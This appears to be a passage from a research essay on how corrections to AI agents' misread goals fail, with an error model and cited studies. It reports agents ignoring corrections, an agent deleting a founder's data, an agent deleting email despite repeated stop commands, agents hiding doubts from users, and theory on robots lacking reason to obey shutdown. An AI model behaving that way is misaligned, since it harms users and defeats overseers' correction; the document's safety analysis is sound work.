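Every verbal correction has this weakness, because it passes through the same goal interpretation as the original instruction. A simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose the agent misreads a fraction p of its goals, people notice a fraction d of those misreadings in time, and a correction fails with probability q. Two groups of tasks stay wrong: those where nobody notices, p(1 − d), and those where somebody notices but the correction fails, pdq. The total is

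p(1 − d) + pdq.

Let p be 10% and d be 80%. If the agent misreads corrections as often as it misreads other instructions, q is 10%, and 2% + 0.8% = 2.8% of tasks stay wrong. Suppose instead that the same cause makes the agent misread both the instruction and the correction, so that q is 90%. Then 2% + 7.2% = 9.2% of tasks stay wrong, only slightly fewer than the 10% with no corrections.

A thermostat that takes "hot" to mean "cold" would be in the second situation. If someone says the room is too hot, it turns up the heating, and if they repeat the complaint, it turns up the heating again. A correction is most useful when it doesn't depend on whatever went wrong the first time. "Lower the temperature to 18 degrees", for example, might work because it avoids the word "hot".

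With a 90% failure rate, whether repeating a correction helps also depends on how the failures are distributed. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, a user will probably succeed within seven tries. But if nine in ten misreadings can't be corrected and the tenth is easy to fix, repeating the correction achieves nothing.

Theorists have found the same dependence. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that a robot that is uncertain what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) responds that the robot can lack this reason if its model of what people want is wrong. In its main example, a sign error turns good outcomes into bad ones, so the robot may have no reason to obey a shutdown command.

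### How often corrections fail

The software jobs give one estimate of q under good conditions. The simulated client answered from the full requirements, and a separate supervisor agent checked each answer for accuracy. Depending on the model, the agent still gave a wrong account of 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, which is close to the optimistic case. The agent also explained another 6.1–7.8% of all requirements correctly but produced software that failed to meet them.

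*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from real work at Meta, where a system watches coding agents and inserts a correction when it detects a problem. One category, "specification drift", covers agents that ignore instructions or make changes nobody requested. These agents recovered in 87.8% of cases with one correction and in 78.5% of conversations that needed several. The corresponding failure rates, 12.2% and 21.5%, leave 3.0% and 3.7% of tasks still wrong in the model.

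These recovery rates probably overstate the effect of the corrections, because some agents would have recovered anyway. In a separate comparison, Nanda and colleagues ran the detector with and without corrections. The corrections reduced the rate of all detected misbehavior from 18.6% to 15.1%, a much smaller effect. In a sample of failures they examined by hand, the most common reason was that the agent had ignored the correction (37%).

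Correcting a web agent in the middle of a task worked less well. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) started agents on a mistaken request and supplied the right one partway through. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, then succeeded in just over half the tasks, compared with almost none when it received no correction. Some of the failures must be due to hard tasks rather than misread corrections.

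The difference between 2.8% and 9.2% depends on whether corrections fail more often on the goals that the agent misread, which none of these studies measures. There is evidence of one common cause, however, the agent's own history. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models of that time often settled on an early guess and did not recover from it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small language models saw a command fail and then repeated it word for word on 19% of items, although they had never chosen it before. The error message made them only slightly less likely to repeat the command, while having the command in the transcript made them much more likely to.

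*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites work in which removing all of an assistant's earlier replies sometimes did no harm to the conversation. A user whose agent keeps returning to the wrong flight may therefore do better to start a new session with a clearer request than to argue in the old one. Starting over would remove the bad history, but it would not fix a fault in the weights.

People also give less helpful corrections than most simulations assume. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person in charge. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would fix it. An ordinary simulated user did this 7% of the time.

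Some corrections are mistaken. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) points out that a robot that accepts every correction may replace one error with another. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), all the models made more errors when users challenged responses that had correctly treated a question as unanswerable. If people wrongly challenge a fraction f of correctly read goals, and a fraction s of those challenges do damage, the total gains a third term, (1 − p)fs. With f at 5% and s at 40%, this term raises the total by 1.8 percentage points, from 2.8% to 4.6%.

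### When the correction comes too late

The parameter d includes only the misreadings that people notice in time, and some actions leave them very little time. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction. If an agent buys a non-refundable ticket and the user then asks for the cheaper one, the user ends up paying for both, even if the agent understands the correction perfectly.

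Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. But agents take many actions. In early 2026, about one in a thousand stretches of unattended work in Anthropic's coding tool lasted more than 45 minutes. An agent taking one action every ten seconds would take 270 actions in that time, and about two would be irreversible at the average rate. This is a rough estimate, because the rate for coding may differ from the rate for other work.

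As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting instead of approving each action is sensible if someone is watching and the mistakes are reversible, but it protects much less against a single bad command. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, describes a founder who could do nothing when a coding agent he was monitoring deleted his company's data.

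Even an agent that is slow enough to stop may not obey a command to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent was deleting her email despite repeated commands to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost her instruction to seek approval when the program condensed its context, and she had to shut it down on the computer that ran it. The original failure was therefore in the interface rather than a clean misreading. Her experience is still a good reason to have an off switch that doesn't require the agent to interpret anything.

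Making actions reversible helps only if the user finds out about them. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a way to undo their actions. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted when a second record existed, but 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

Many copies of one agent can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose 1,000 copies handle the same kind of request, each with a 10% chance of misreading it. If the errors are independent, about 100 copies go wrong, and the first few complaints reveal the problem. If all the copies read the request the same way, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 go wrong at once. The average number of errors is the same, but when they happen together, people have much less chance to see the first and correct the rest. Running one copy first would restore most of that chance. However,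 a single change to the instructions can repair a fault that every copy shares.

Using copies to check each other adds little. For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten forecasters from different model families, with a correlation of about 0.4, were worth 2.2. Forecasting is a different task from reading instructions, but copies of one model can make the same mistakes in both. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability.

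### When the encoder needs retraining

Rewording an instruction can correct a misreading only if some other wording would lead the system to pursue what the person wanted in that situation. For the robot that couldn't switch on the "hot plate", "switch on the stove" worked. A robot that brings the soup whatever anyone asks needs retraining, because no rewording will help.

Retraining has to change the part of the system that causes the error. In the building whose permitted and forbidden rooms have the same features, the encoder has to learn new features and the policy has to learn to use them. If the encoder already separates "milk" from "soup" but the arm still goes to the soup, improving the encoder may not help.

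It is less clear whether a repair carries over to other goals. The most encouraging evidence is about asking questions rather than encoding goals. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Training on database tasks alone improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than on the kind of task it had trained on. The evidence from robots is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues' retrained policy coped with moved objects but still took the bowl when someone asked for a different object.

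Experiments on goal encoders have mostly compared their overall success, which doesn't show whether fixing one confusion fixes others. A simple test could use the agent on the number line, which could not tell goal 4 from goal 6 when it stood at 5. Researchers could retrain its encoder and policy on that pair alone, then ask the agent to go to 3 or 7, and to goals on either side of other starting points. If it went the right way each time, the encoder would have learned direction in general. If it succeeded only with 4 and 6, researchers would have to find and fix every other confused pair separately.
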